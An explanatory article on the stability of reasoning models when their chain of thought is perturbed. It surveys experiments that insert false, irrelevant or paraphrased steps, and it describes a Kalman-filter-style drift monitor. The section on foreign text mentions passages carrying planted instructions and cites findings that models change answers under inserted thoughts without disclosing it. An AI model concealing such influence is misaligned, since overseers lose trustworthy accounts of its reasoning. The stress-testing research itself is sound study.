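# Stability of Language-Model Reasoning Under Perturbation

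## Reasoning traces and the changes made to them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives a final answer. This work is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to many thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Research on the stability of reasoning examines whether a model still reaches the same answer when something changes its trace partway through, how much longer it takes to get there, and whether its output gives any sign of the change. A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to the trace in order to observe its effect.

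### Token by token

Language models produce text in a loop, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe in a few lines. The model takes the text so far, the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the prefix and starts again. For a question q and the tokens w₁, w₂, … that follow it, this gives

P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

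Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier tokens, so a change to the fifth token can change every factor from the sixth onwards. Nothing in the expression depends on who wrote a token. A sentence typed by an experimenter enters the computation in the same way as one the model sampled, and an altered step becomes part of what the model reasons from. Recovery is possible because the prefix still contains the question and the unaltered earlier steps, including the material that contradicts a false step.

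Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the top token and a higher temperature spreads it out. Two sampled runs can differ even when they start from the same unaltered prefix, so researchers need fresh continuations from that prefix (a resampling control) before they can attribute a difference to the perturbation.

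### Training, and access to the trace

Models learn to reason at length in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of trace that ended in a right answer more probable. In distillation, a "student" model trains on traces that a stronger "teacher" wrote. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) counts a model trained either way as a reasoning model. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which appear in most of this research, learned from the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) calls the usual result solo reasoning, because the model has learned to reason entirely on its own. Its training may have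 included very little text inserted by another writer in the middle of a trace.

To put text inside a model's reasoning, an experimenter needs control over the prefix, which is the text the model continues from. Open-weight models allow this because their developers have published the parameters for download, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and set every token of the prefix, including those inside the reasoning. Writing the opening of a model's output and letting the model continue from there is called prefilling.

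Closed services mostly prevent users from changing a model's reasoning. Anthropic allows prefilling only when extended thinking, its name for reasoning before an answer, is switched off (*Prefill Claude's response*). Users of most Claude 4 models get either a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty reasoning field, and the server ignores any text they add to that field (*Building with extended thinking*). The reasoning also comes back encrypted, and the service returns an error if a user has changed the messages, tools or system prompt that preceded it (*Preserved thinking*). That rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since the end of August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic says it is meant to stop outsiders from distilling Claude's reasoning into their own models. Researchers face similar limits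 with other companies' models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how models follow paths in images, had to count self-corrections in summaries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash as well as for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The experiments use fairly small open-weight models. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and Li and Goyal tested fifteen spanning the same range. Outsiders have little means of checking how far the results carry over to the largest closed models.

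### Altering a step

The procedure is much the same across studies. The experimenter cuts a finished trace into steps, keeps the steps up to some point, alters one of them (usually the last), and has the model write the rest. The text given to the model is called the prefix, and the text it adds is the continuation. Jia and Mu (2026) explain in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* why the model has to continue the trace directly. If the experimenter showed it the altered reasoning and asked for the answer in a new turn, the model could simply work the problem out again from the question.

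What counts as a step varies. von Recum and colleagues split at blank lines, which reasoning models tend to put between paragraphs, and locate step i by the share of the trace's characters written by the end of it:

tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|)

where |Rⱼ| is the length of step j. A change at t = 0.3 comes just under a third of the way through. Li and Goyal instead count tokens and cut at the nearest end of a sentence.

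A small problem shows what the alterations look like. Nadia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model might write three steps:

1. Each pen costs 3 dollars, and she buys 4.
2. So the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
3. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars.

Suppose the experimenter cuts the trace after step 2 and replaces that step. A paraphrased step would be "Four pens at 3 dollars apiece come to 12 dollars." An irrelevant one would be "The Danube passes through ten countries on its way to the Black Sea." A false one would be "So the pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars." A model that builds on the false step will answer 6.

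The sentence about the Danube isn't misleading, but it replaces the step that contained the 12, so the model must work out that number again. False steps also differ in how they can be detected. The error in "4 × 3 = 14" is visible in the step itself, but "4 + 3 = 7" is correct arithmetic, so detecting the error requires checking the question, which calls for a product. Jia and Mu use both kinds on school mathematics problems, changing a number in some traces and an operator in others. For multiple-choice and logic questions, they use verbal equivalents, such as confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one.

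### Sorting perturbations by intent and by entry point

Von Recum and colleagues use seven interventions, which they call benign, neutral or adversarial depending on whether the aim is to preserve the meaning, add noise or mislead. The benign ones are a paraphrase and a correct step by another model. The neutral ones are a random paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters scattered through a step until a third of it is gibberish. The adversarial ones are a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a chain of thought about another topic.

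These labels describe what the experimenter intended, which can differ from what ends up in the trace. One problem in the paper concerns a two-digit number: putting a 5 in front of it gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong continuation" printed for this problem is that the new number equals 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. A language model wrote the wrong steps, and at least this one is correct (the original number is 64). The paraphrase raises a different difficulty because it rewrites the whole trace up to the cut, while the other six interventions affect only the last step. If paraphrasing has a larger effect, the amount of rewritten text may be part of the reason. The opening of an unrelated chain of thought is irrelevant in content but counts as adversarial, because it could lead the model to continue with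 the wrong task.

Perturbations also differ in where they enter. The table uses the pens again.

| Entry point | Meaning-preserving | Irrelevant | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "What does Nadia get back?" | A sentence on the shop's opening hours | "My teacher says the answer is 6" |
| Trace | Step 2 in other words | The Danube | 4 × 3 = 14 |
| Tool result | A calculator returns "12.00" | A search returns the history of the pen | A calculator returns 14 |
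| Numerical computation | Same text, different rounding | – | – |

The last row differs from the others because nobody edits any text. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced differences between greedy runs of the same model on the same prompt to this effect. Changing the type or number of graphics processors, or how many prompts they handled at once, was enough to cause them. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the two runs had different prefixes from then on.

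Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, produced the same effect by switching between two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts led to different outputs. The changes occurred mostly where the two leading candidate tokens were nearly tied. This complicates stability studies, because a comparison between an altered and an unaltered run may include some of this variation even at temperature zero.

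### Foreign text in ordinary use

Jia and Mu concede that their perturbations are unnatural. No model would bring up the Danube on its own in the middle of a sum about pens, so the experiments may not show how models behave in normal operation. Jia and Mu defend the perturbations as a stand-in for the increasingly common situations in which a model has to continue from a wrong step it didn't write.

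Tools are the obvious source of outside text in a reasoning trace. A model that can search, run code or query a database reasons for a while, calls the tool, and then continues reasoning with the result in its prefix. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) uses such an agent as a test case. At each of thirty steps, the agent formulates a query, retrieves a passage and updates its internal state. The passage may be outdated or irrelevant, or it may contain instructions that someone planted.

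A model may also receive another model's unfinished work. One agent may give a sub-task to a second agent and get its trace back. Li and Goyal describe set-ups in which a large model leaves routine checking to a smaller one and both write into a single trace.

Sometimes the software running the model edits the reasoning trace. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains models to backtrack by issuing a command to abandon a line of reasoning. The software then cuts the text back to an earlier point and may insert a short summary of what went wrong, which the model never writes itself. Learning to issue the command did not by itself teach the model how to continue after such an insertion, so the training data had to include artificial examples. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) tries a repair in which the software deletes a faulty step and everything after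 it, then has the model continue reasoning from what remains.

In that last procedure, the model is told that a step is missing. Markers also usually separate tool results from the model's own words. In most experiments, the altered step has no such label and reads as the model's own work, so it is probably more like a silently edited trace than a bad search result. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that thoughts inserted into reasoning traces change models' answers, and that the models do not disclose the influence.

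### Accuracy and stability

The usual measure of a reasoning model is its accuracy, the share of problems it gets right. It would be convenient if accuracy also showed how well a model copes with a disturbed trace, but there is a simple reason why it can't. Write r for a complete trace and a for the right answer. Then

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

with the sum running over all possible traces. Accuracy on a question is thus an average over traces, and each trace counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. A trace with the Danube in the middle has a weight of practically nothing. The model could fail every time from that trace, or succeed every time, and its accuracy would look the same.

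Li and Goyal found gaps of this sort in practice. They took questions that all fifteen of their models had solved eight times out of eight, and inserted the beginning of each model's own reasoning about a different question. Qwen3-1.7B still got 98.4% of the mathematics questions right, while AM-Thinking-32B, which has the highest average of the fifteen on the ordinary mathematics benchmarks, got 33.4%. The inserted text differed between models, and because its length was a fixed fraction of the trace it came from, models that wrote longer traces were given longer distractions. This might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

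Stability does not guarantee accuracy either, as Or points out. A model that misread the price of a pen as 2 dollars and kept answering 12 after every perturbation would be very stable but wrong.

Or proposes to describe stability by three properties instead. Detectability means that a deviation produces a signal that distinguishes it from normal operation. Bounded divergence means that a disturbed run stays within a limit, fixed in advance, of a stated reference. Recoverability means that the system can come back within set bounds after a deviation, whether or not the answer it then gives is correct. Or's formal versions borrow from filtering theory, the branch of engineering that estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, and apply to agents that use tools. The experiments that edit traces come from other groups, which don't always use these terms in the same way. Li and Goyal, for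 example, define recoverability as the rate of correct final answers after a distraction, regardless of the reasoning that led to them.

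## What one altered step does to length and answer

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether a model that can solve a problem still solves it after someone alters its reasoning. They needed problems that every model could solve, because otherwise they couldn't attribute a wrong answer to the alteration. They started with olympiad mathematics problems that had numerical answers and that the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had solved, ran the nine models they were testing on them, and selected 600 that all nine got right. They chose 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles in the same way.

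Von Recum and colleagues then cut each model's own correct trace at t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, applied each of the seven interventions at each cut, and had the same model write eight continuations. That makes 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 continuations for every problem and model, or about 2.9 million in total. They presented the results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Their main measure is majority robustness, the share of altered traces from which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Suppose each continuation is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a trace passes is then

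P(K ≥ 5) = Σ C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5, 6, 7, 8

where K is the number of right answers and C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k continuations out of eight. For p = 0.85 this comes to about 0.98, so a model that gets roughly one continuation in seven wrong can still look almost perfect.

### Accuracy by model and position

On this measure, most of the models score close to 100% on the mathematics problems after most interventions. Larger models generally do better than smaller ones, and early alterations do more harm than late ones. The paper gives these results only as plots, but its appendix has tables of a stricter measure, labeled "robustness metrics". The standard deviations beside it are consistent with its being the share of single continuations that reach the right answer. Here is that share in percent for five of the models on mathematics, first for a cut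 at t = 0.1 and then for one at t = 0.9.

| Model | Correct step | False step | Unrelated opening | Random paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 → 96.2 | 81.6 → 93.3 | 82.5 → 87.4 | 73.0 → 83.1 | 79.1 → 94.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 → 99.2 | 91.7 → 99.0 | 90.5 → 99.0 | 93.3 → 98.8 | 77.9 → 96.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 → 99.8 | 98.8 → 99.7 | 91.8 → 98.8 | 98.0 → 99.1 | 81.3 → 96.9 |
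| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 → 99.8 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 48.7 → 80.4 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 99.5 → 99.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 96.6 → 87.7 | 84.7 → 76.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 |

A false step does little damage here. The same outside model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote both the correct and the false steps, so the two columns are a fair comparison. The false step lowers the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics by about three points and the larger models' scores by less than two. On the logic puzzles, it lowers the smallest model's score by between 8 and 13 points, depending on the position. The actual drop may be somewhat larger, since at least one of the supposedly false steps was true.

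Late alterations disrupt most models less than early ones, probably because a late cut leaves more correct work to build on and less still to do. On mathematics, however, QwQ-32B's accuracy after a random paragraph or an unrelated opening falls as the cut moves later, and the paper doesn't explain why.

EXAONE-Deep-32B has a more specific weakness to the unrelated opening, a single sentence such as "Okay, so I need to think about how quantum entanglement works." When this sentence comes early, fewer than half of EXAONE's continuations get back to the right answer on mathematics, and only 41% do on logic. The figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has less than a quarter of the parameters, are 95% and 90%. The general finding of robustness therefore has large exceptions, and Li and Goyal's less favourable results, with much longer distractions, are less surprising than they first seem.

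Paraphrasing lowers the distilled models' accuracy more consistently than any other perturbation, even though it is supposed to be harmless. The amount of rewritten text is unlikely to be the reason, because accuracy falls most at t = 0.1, where only a tenth of the trace is rewritten, and least at t = 0.9.

Paraphrasing may also lower accuracy by losing content, but this is probably not the main cause. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases per domain with their originals, and it judged 93% equivalent in mathematics, 92% in logic and 98% in science. If lost content were the main cause, accuracy should fall least in science. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy falls more in science than in mathematics, from 79.8% of continuations right after a correct step to 55.5% after an early paraphrase.

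The paraphrase hardly affects EXAONE and QwQ, though, and on logic the smallest model does better after the paraphrase than after a correct step (72.8% against 64.6% at t = 0.1).

### Repeated errors and swapped models

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five false steps in succession on the logic puzzles at t = 0.3, letting the model write one paragraph of its own between each error and the next. The accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 63.4% after one error to 45.6% after five, and nearly two-thirds of that drop came from the second error. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, from 98.4% to 93.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 99.8% to 99.1% for both QwQ and EXAONE.

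Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved from 95.9% after one error to 98.2% after five. The extra errors are unlikely to have helped it, so differences of two or three points in these tests may have causes other than the errors.

In another test, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun, again after an intervention at t = 0.3. The table gives majority robustness in percent. The paper doesn't name the problems, but the values match those for the logic puzzles.

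| Continued the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Changing which model continues the trace shifts accuracy by more than 30 points, compared with about three at most for changing which model began it. QwQ can continue a small model's altered trace and nearly always reach the correct answer. The small model gains less than two points when QwQ writes the first third of the trace.

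Von Recum and colleagues conclude that overall capability is the primary factor in robustness. That seems right, and the table may mostly reflect how good each model is at logic puzzles rather than robustness as a separate property.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gets only 70% of continuations right even after a correct step at the same position, so most of its failures in the first row would probably have occurred without the alteration.

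### Longer and shorter traces

Von Recum and colleagues also compared the length of each altered trace, excluding the inserted text, with the length of the model's original trace on the same problem. The means and medians below are calculated from their figures for the nine models. All values are percentage changes.

| Intervention | Mean of nine models | Median | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
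| Correct step | +50 | +6 | +404 |
| Paraphrase | +28 | −37 | +331 |
| Random paragraph | +229 | +158 | +625 |
| Random characters | +86 | +18 | +502 |
| False step | +58 | +16 | +390 |
| Invented fact | +64 | +20 | +392 |
| Unrelated opening | +96 | +35 | +441 |

A random Wikipedia paragraph unrelated to the problem lengthens traces by far the most, with increases ranging from 53% for EXAONE to 665% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Random characters lengthen traces by more than 50% in only three models. A plausible false step usually adds between 9% and 20%.

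Paraphrasing a step shortens the traces of seven of the nine models, by between 22% and 62%. The mean change is nevertheless +28%, because traces become 238% longer for Llama-Nemotron-8B and 331% longer for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The median change is negative and is the better guide here. The paper's breakdown by position uses the same kind of mean and shows an increase at all five positions, although the accompanying text describes paraphrasing as shortening traces.

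Part of the shortening could come from how the lengths were counted. A paraphrase replaces everything up to the cut, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the count excludes all of that text. At t = 0.1 this could account for at most about ten percentage points, and four of the five models had traces 59% to 61% shorter at that position, so most of the effect is probably real.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus's traces, by contrast, grow about fivefold after a correct step and slightly less after a false one, so the step's content can hardly explain the growth. Its original traces may have been unusually short, or something in the set-up may make it write more whenever it continues a trace.

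Using the correct step as the baseline roughly corrects for this. Phi's traces are then 44% longer after a random paragraph, 3% shorter after a false step and 14% shorter after a paraphrase, much like the other models' traces. Nemotron remains an outlier, because its traces are about three times as long after a paraphrase as after a correct step.

### The missing resampling control

The paper and its appendix report no control in which Phi generates new continuations from the unaltered prefix. Such a control would have shown directly whether Phi writes more even without an intervention.

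Choosing problems the model has already solved doesn't make up for this, because the model may fail on the next attempt and that failure would count as an effect of the intervention. On science problems, QwQ gets 92% to 93% of continuations right at every position, after both correct and false steps. The remaining 7% to 8% look like its ordinary error rate on these questions.

The correct step is the closest thing to a control, but another model wrote it. When given a correct step about the two-digit number, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and checked the step with an example before moving on. It might not have made that check after an unaltered prefix.

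### Doubt as a recovery mechanism

Remarks like this one are central to how von Recum and colleagues explain recovery. They noticed that models often express doubt just after an intervention, so they had a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant information. In 20-sentence stretches of unaltered traces, the share of such sentences was 0.153.

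The share rises after every intervention except the paraphrase. The rise is smallest after a correct step and larger after noise or misleading text, and it fades within about five sentences. In paraphrased text the share is only 0.068, and it stays low, at 0.076, in what the model writes next. The paper's example shows why. The original trace contains "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and "Let me see", while the paraphrase reads like a textbook, and the model continues in that tone.

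From this, von Recum and colleagues argue that doubt helps a model return to the right path. They argue that a paraphrase suppresses doubt, so the model checks less, stops sooner and makes more mistakes.

The judge's question also covers irrelevant information, so a model that remarks on a stray passage about the Civil War counts as doubtful by definition. The rise in doubt after a random paragraph therefore shows only that the model noticed the paragraph, not that doubt caused the recovery.

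The judge also makes mistakes. In a validation set of 400 sentences, it flagged 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt, and two of the ten largest groups of "doubtful" sentences are ordinary mathematics, such as "Compute GCD(30, 240) = 30." The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the baseline of 0.153.

The link to accuracy is even weaker. Traces that end in the right answer contain only slightly more doubt than those that don't. EXAONE and QwQ write 22% and 44% less after a paraphrase without becoming noticeably less accurate on mathematics. Nemotron writes far more, but its accuracy still drops from 99.3% after a correct step to 80.4% after a paraphrase at t = 0.1, so stopping too soon can't explain the loss.

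Von Recum and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish altered traces from unaltered ones using the models' activations, the internal numbers computed at the end of the prefix. For paraphrases, accuracy reached 99.6% in the later layers, higher than for most other interventions. The activations clearly reflect the difference in style, but this doesn't establish that the difference causes the wrong answers.

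### Adding "Wait"

To test the effect of doubt more directly, von Recum and colleagues appended "Wait" immediately after each intervention on the logic puzzles and measured the change in majority robustness. These are the average gains across models, in percentage points.

| Intervention | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening | 20.5 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Random paragraph | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
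| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Invented fact | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| False step | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Correct step | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The large gain of 20.5 points comes from the intervention that left the most room for improvement. On these puzzles, an average of 75% of continuations across the nine models are right after an early unrelated opening, compared with 94% after a correct step. "Wait" appears to close nearly the whole gap, though the comparison is approximate because the gains are in majority robustness and these averages are in single continuations. EXAONE, which had the most trouble with unrelated openings, also gains the most from "Wait" at t = 0.1, while QwQ gains almost nothing.

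"Wait" probably works so well here because it interrupts the model just as it mistakenly starts on the new task introduced by the unrelated opening. The original question is still in the prefix, so the model can return to it.

A false step poses a different problem because the model has to find the error, and "Wait" doesn't identify it. Adding "Wait" raises accuracy by less than one point in this case, but accuracy after a false step was already 92%, so there was little room for improvement.

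The paraphrase matters most for the proposed mechanism. If lost doubt causes the damage, restoring doubt should repair it. After an early paraphrase, accuracy on logic averages 89%, about five points below the figure for a correct step. Adding "Wait" recovers roughly three of those points, which partly supports the mechanism. The test may understate the role of doubt, because a single word at the cut can't restore the habit of checking throughout the trace. A more conclusive experiment would put the hedges back into the paraphrased text and change nothing else.

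### A faulty solution from someone else

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models continue a supplied solution instead of their own reasoning. Each model received a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the first steps of the dataset's worked solution, and had to complete it. The steps were either intact or contained one of five alterations. The intact version provides the matched baseline for accuracy that von Recum and colleagues' study lacks. Because nothing has to be inserted into a hidden trace, the design also works with closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

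The first alteration changes the result of a calculation, as in 9 × 4 = 15. The second converts a correct result into another unit, such as minutes into seconds. The third keeps the correct equation but adds that the problem's author believes a false one. The fourth removes intermediate steps, and the fifth adds superfluous remarks. The table gives the change in accuracy from the intact to the altered version, in percentage points.

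| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | −18.0 | −58 | −35 | −25 | +1 |
| Changed unit | −8.6 | −33 | −7 | −20 | −2 |
| False claim by the author | −2.8 | −7 | −17 | +2 | +1 |
| Skipped steps | −2.2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | −4 | +1 |

Wrong results reduce accuracy the most, and model size helps most against them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy on altered solutions by its accuracy on intact ones and related this ratio to the number of parameters. For wrong results, the ratio rises by about 0.19 with every tenfold increase in size. It rises by 0.065 for changed units, about 0.03 for skipped steps and false claims, and 0.006 for extra remarks. These slopes are rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed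 models, which they put at between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

The abstract reports a loss of 20% to 30% from changed units even for the largest models, but in the tables GPT-5.2 loses eight points and the largest open-weight models lose between one and seven. Some questions also don't specify a unit, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, so a correct answer in seconds may count as wrong. Extra remarks have a tiny effect, which may partly be because of how they built the test. In one of their examples, the padded solution already contains the final answer, and the model only has to copy it.

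A false statement inserted into a solution can lead a model to make a different error from the one in the statement. Ministral 8B received a correct solution to a problem about someone who adds five squats a day, followed by the claim that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model reinterpreted the question so that the daily increase itself kept growing, and answered 60 instead of 45, without adopting the false claim.

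The contrast with von Recum and colleagues is sharpest for small models. Llama 3.1 8B is right 61% of the time after a wrong result in a school problem, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B is right in 92% to 99% of continuations after a false step in an olympiad problem. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has learned to reason at length, and it continues a long trace of its own with many correct steps around the error. Llama 3.1 8B is given a few steps written by someone else and asked to finish the solution. The errors also differ, since a wrong number in a short solution usually carries through to the answer. The two experiments can't show which of these differences matters most, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they didn't isolate the effect of training.

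High scores in the supplied-solution test can also have more than one explanation. Jia and Mu warned that in such set-ups a model can start again from the question. When one solution contained 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated every amount and described the 89 as a typo. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also recalculated everything, but never mentioned the 89. Both answers count as correct, and accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish either from a silent bypass, in which the model never uses the altered step.

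## A definition of stability borrowed from filtering theory

Or's definition of stability depends on a signal that a monitor can compute at every step while the system is running, and it doesn't use the final answer. The signal and much of the vocabulary come from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking things like aircraft and ships.

### Prediction, innovation and correction

A Kalman filter estimates quantities that nobody can measure exactly, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and the Apollo navigation computer ran an early version. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, start from two equations:

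x′ = Fx + Bu + w

z = Hx′ + v

Here x is the state at one moment (say, position and speed) and x′ is the state at the next. F describes how the state changes by itself, Bu is the effect of steering or other known inputs, and w is random noise. The sensor reading is z, the matrix H picks out the parts of the state that the sensor measures, and v is the sensor's noise.

At each step the filter predicts the new state from its old estimate x̂. It then subtracts the measurement it expected from the one that arrived, which gives the innovation ν, and corrects the prediction by a multiple of ν:

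x̂ₚ = Fx̂ + Bu (prediction)

ν = z − Hx̂ₚ (innovation)

x̂′ = x̂ₚ + Kν (correction)

The multiplier K is the gain. P is the covariance of the old estimate's error, and Q and R are the covariances of w and v. The prediction then has covariance P̃ = FPFᵀ + Q, the innovation has covariance S = HP̃Hᵀ + R, and the gain is K = P̃HᵀS⁻¹. A noisy sensor makes R large and the gain small, so the estimate stays near the prediction. An uncertain prediction has the opposite effect.

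Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a straight track with a sensor that measures its position every half second. The filter starts with position 0 and speed 4 metres per second, so it predicts position 2. The sensor reads 1.8, so the innovation is −0.2. With the variances in the example, S is 1.30 and the gain is 0.97 for position and 0.38 for speed, which gives new estimates of 1.81 and 3.92. The filter can correct the speed even though no sensor measures it, because a wrong speed would make the predicted position wrong.

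The next prediction is 3.77 and the next reading is 4.3, so the innovation is 0.53. S has fallen to 0.31 because the filter's estimate has become less uncertain. Dividing the squared innovation by S gives 0.03 for the first step and 0.92 for the second. If the model is right, this ratio averages 1, and values far above 1 suggest a fault. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Satellite Configuration and Fault Duration Time*, analyse this test for satellite navigation, where it detects sudden faults quickly but is less effective on gradual ones.

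### Detectability in control theory

A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its whole state. The robot is observable because successive position measurements determine its speed. If it had only a speed sensor, it would not be observable, because two robots five metres apart could produce identical readings forever.

Detectability is a weaker requirement that allows parts of the state to go unobserved as long as they decay on their own. Suppose the robot's motor starts warm, nobody measures its temperature, and the excess heat halves every minute. An estimate that starts 8 degrees too high will be 4 degrees too high after one minute and 2 degrees too high after two, so the error shrinks without any measurement. If the robot has only a speed sensor, an error in its estimated position never shrinks, so that system is not detectable.

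The property matters because it decides whether a filter gets over a bad start. Without noise, the error of the estimate follows

e(k + 1) = (F − L(k)H) e(k)

where L(k) is a form of the gain. Rawlings, Quah and Müller (2026), in *On asymptotic stability of the time-varying Kalman filter for unstabilizable linear systems*, prove that this error goes to zero from every starting point exactly when two conditions hold. The system must be detectable, and the filter must not begin with complete certainty about a component that neither dies away nor receives any noise. The gain for such a component would stay at zero, and no measurement could ever correct it.

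Researchers also study whether the filter's own uncertainty settles over time. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) likewise treats detectability as the key condition for stable solutions of the equations that govern this uncertainty. But Rawlings and colleagues point out that the uncertainty can settle while the actual error doesn't shrink, even for a linear system with a correct model.

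### Or's definitions

Or describes an agent by a vector xₜ that summarises its beliefs and plans at step t. A function f predicts this state from the previous state, action and observation. A second function h turns the predicted state into the evidence ŷₜ that the agent should receive next. Both functions may be learned, and they may exist only implicitly. The evidence yₜ that arrives can be any signal about the outcome or consistency of the reasoning, and computing it doesn't require the right answer. The first three quantities are

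νₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ (innovation)

eₜ = νₜ² / S (innovation energy)

Dₜ = (eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n (drift score over the last n steps)

Cognitive drift, in Or's terms, occurs when Dₜ exceeds a threshold τ that the experimenter has calibrated on undisturbed runs. He separates it from semantic drift, which measures how far the state has moved from the original task:

sₜ = 1 − cos(xₜ, x₀)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so semantic drift starts at 0 and can reach 2. Drift serves only to evaluate detection and recovery afterwards.

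A system is runtime stable if there are constants B, B′ and δ, with δ between 0 and 1, such that at every step

P(eₜ ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ and P(Dₜ ≤ B′) ≥ 1 − δ.

Detection happens at the first step t₀ where Dₜ > τ. Recovery happens at the first later step where Dₜ ≤ κτ, with κ between 0 and 1, and the recovery time is the number of steps between the two. The recovery threshold is lower than the detection threshold so that a tiny dip below τ doesn't count as recovery. The mean recovery time includes only successful recoveries.

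Several of these terms mean something different in filtering. There, S is the predicted variance of the innovation, and the filter recomputes it at every step. In the robot example, it dropped from 1.30 to 0.31 in half a second. By contrast, Or estimates S once from undisturbed runs and keeps it fixed, so a surprise counts the same whether or not the agent had good reason to expect one.

He also defines S in two ways. An equation gives it as the variance of ν around its mean plus a small constant, while the list of experimental settings gives it as the average of ν². The difference would hardly matter for a Kalman filter, whose innovations average zero, but Or's experiment uses a distance, which is never negative. If that distance averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, S would be about 0.01 under the first definition and 0.26 under the second, and the energy of the same innovation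 would differ by a factor of 26.

The meaning of detectability changes the most. In control theory, it is a property of the equations that one can check before the system runs. In Or's usage, it is a monitor's ability to notice a deviation, which is closer to the fault test in satellite navigation. A system can have either property without the other. The robot with a speed sensor isn't detectable in the control-theory sense, but a monitor could still notice a sudden fault in that sensor.

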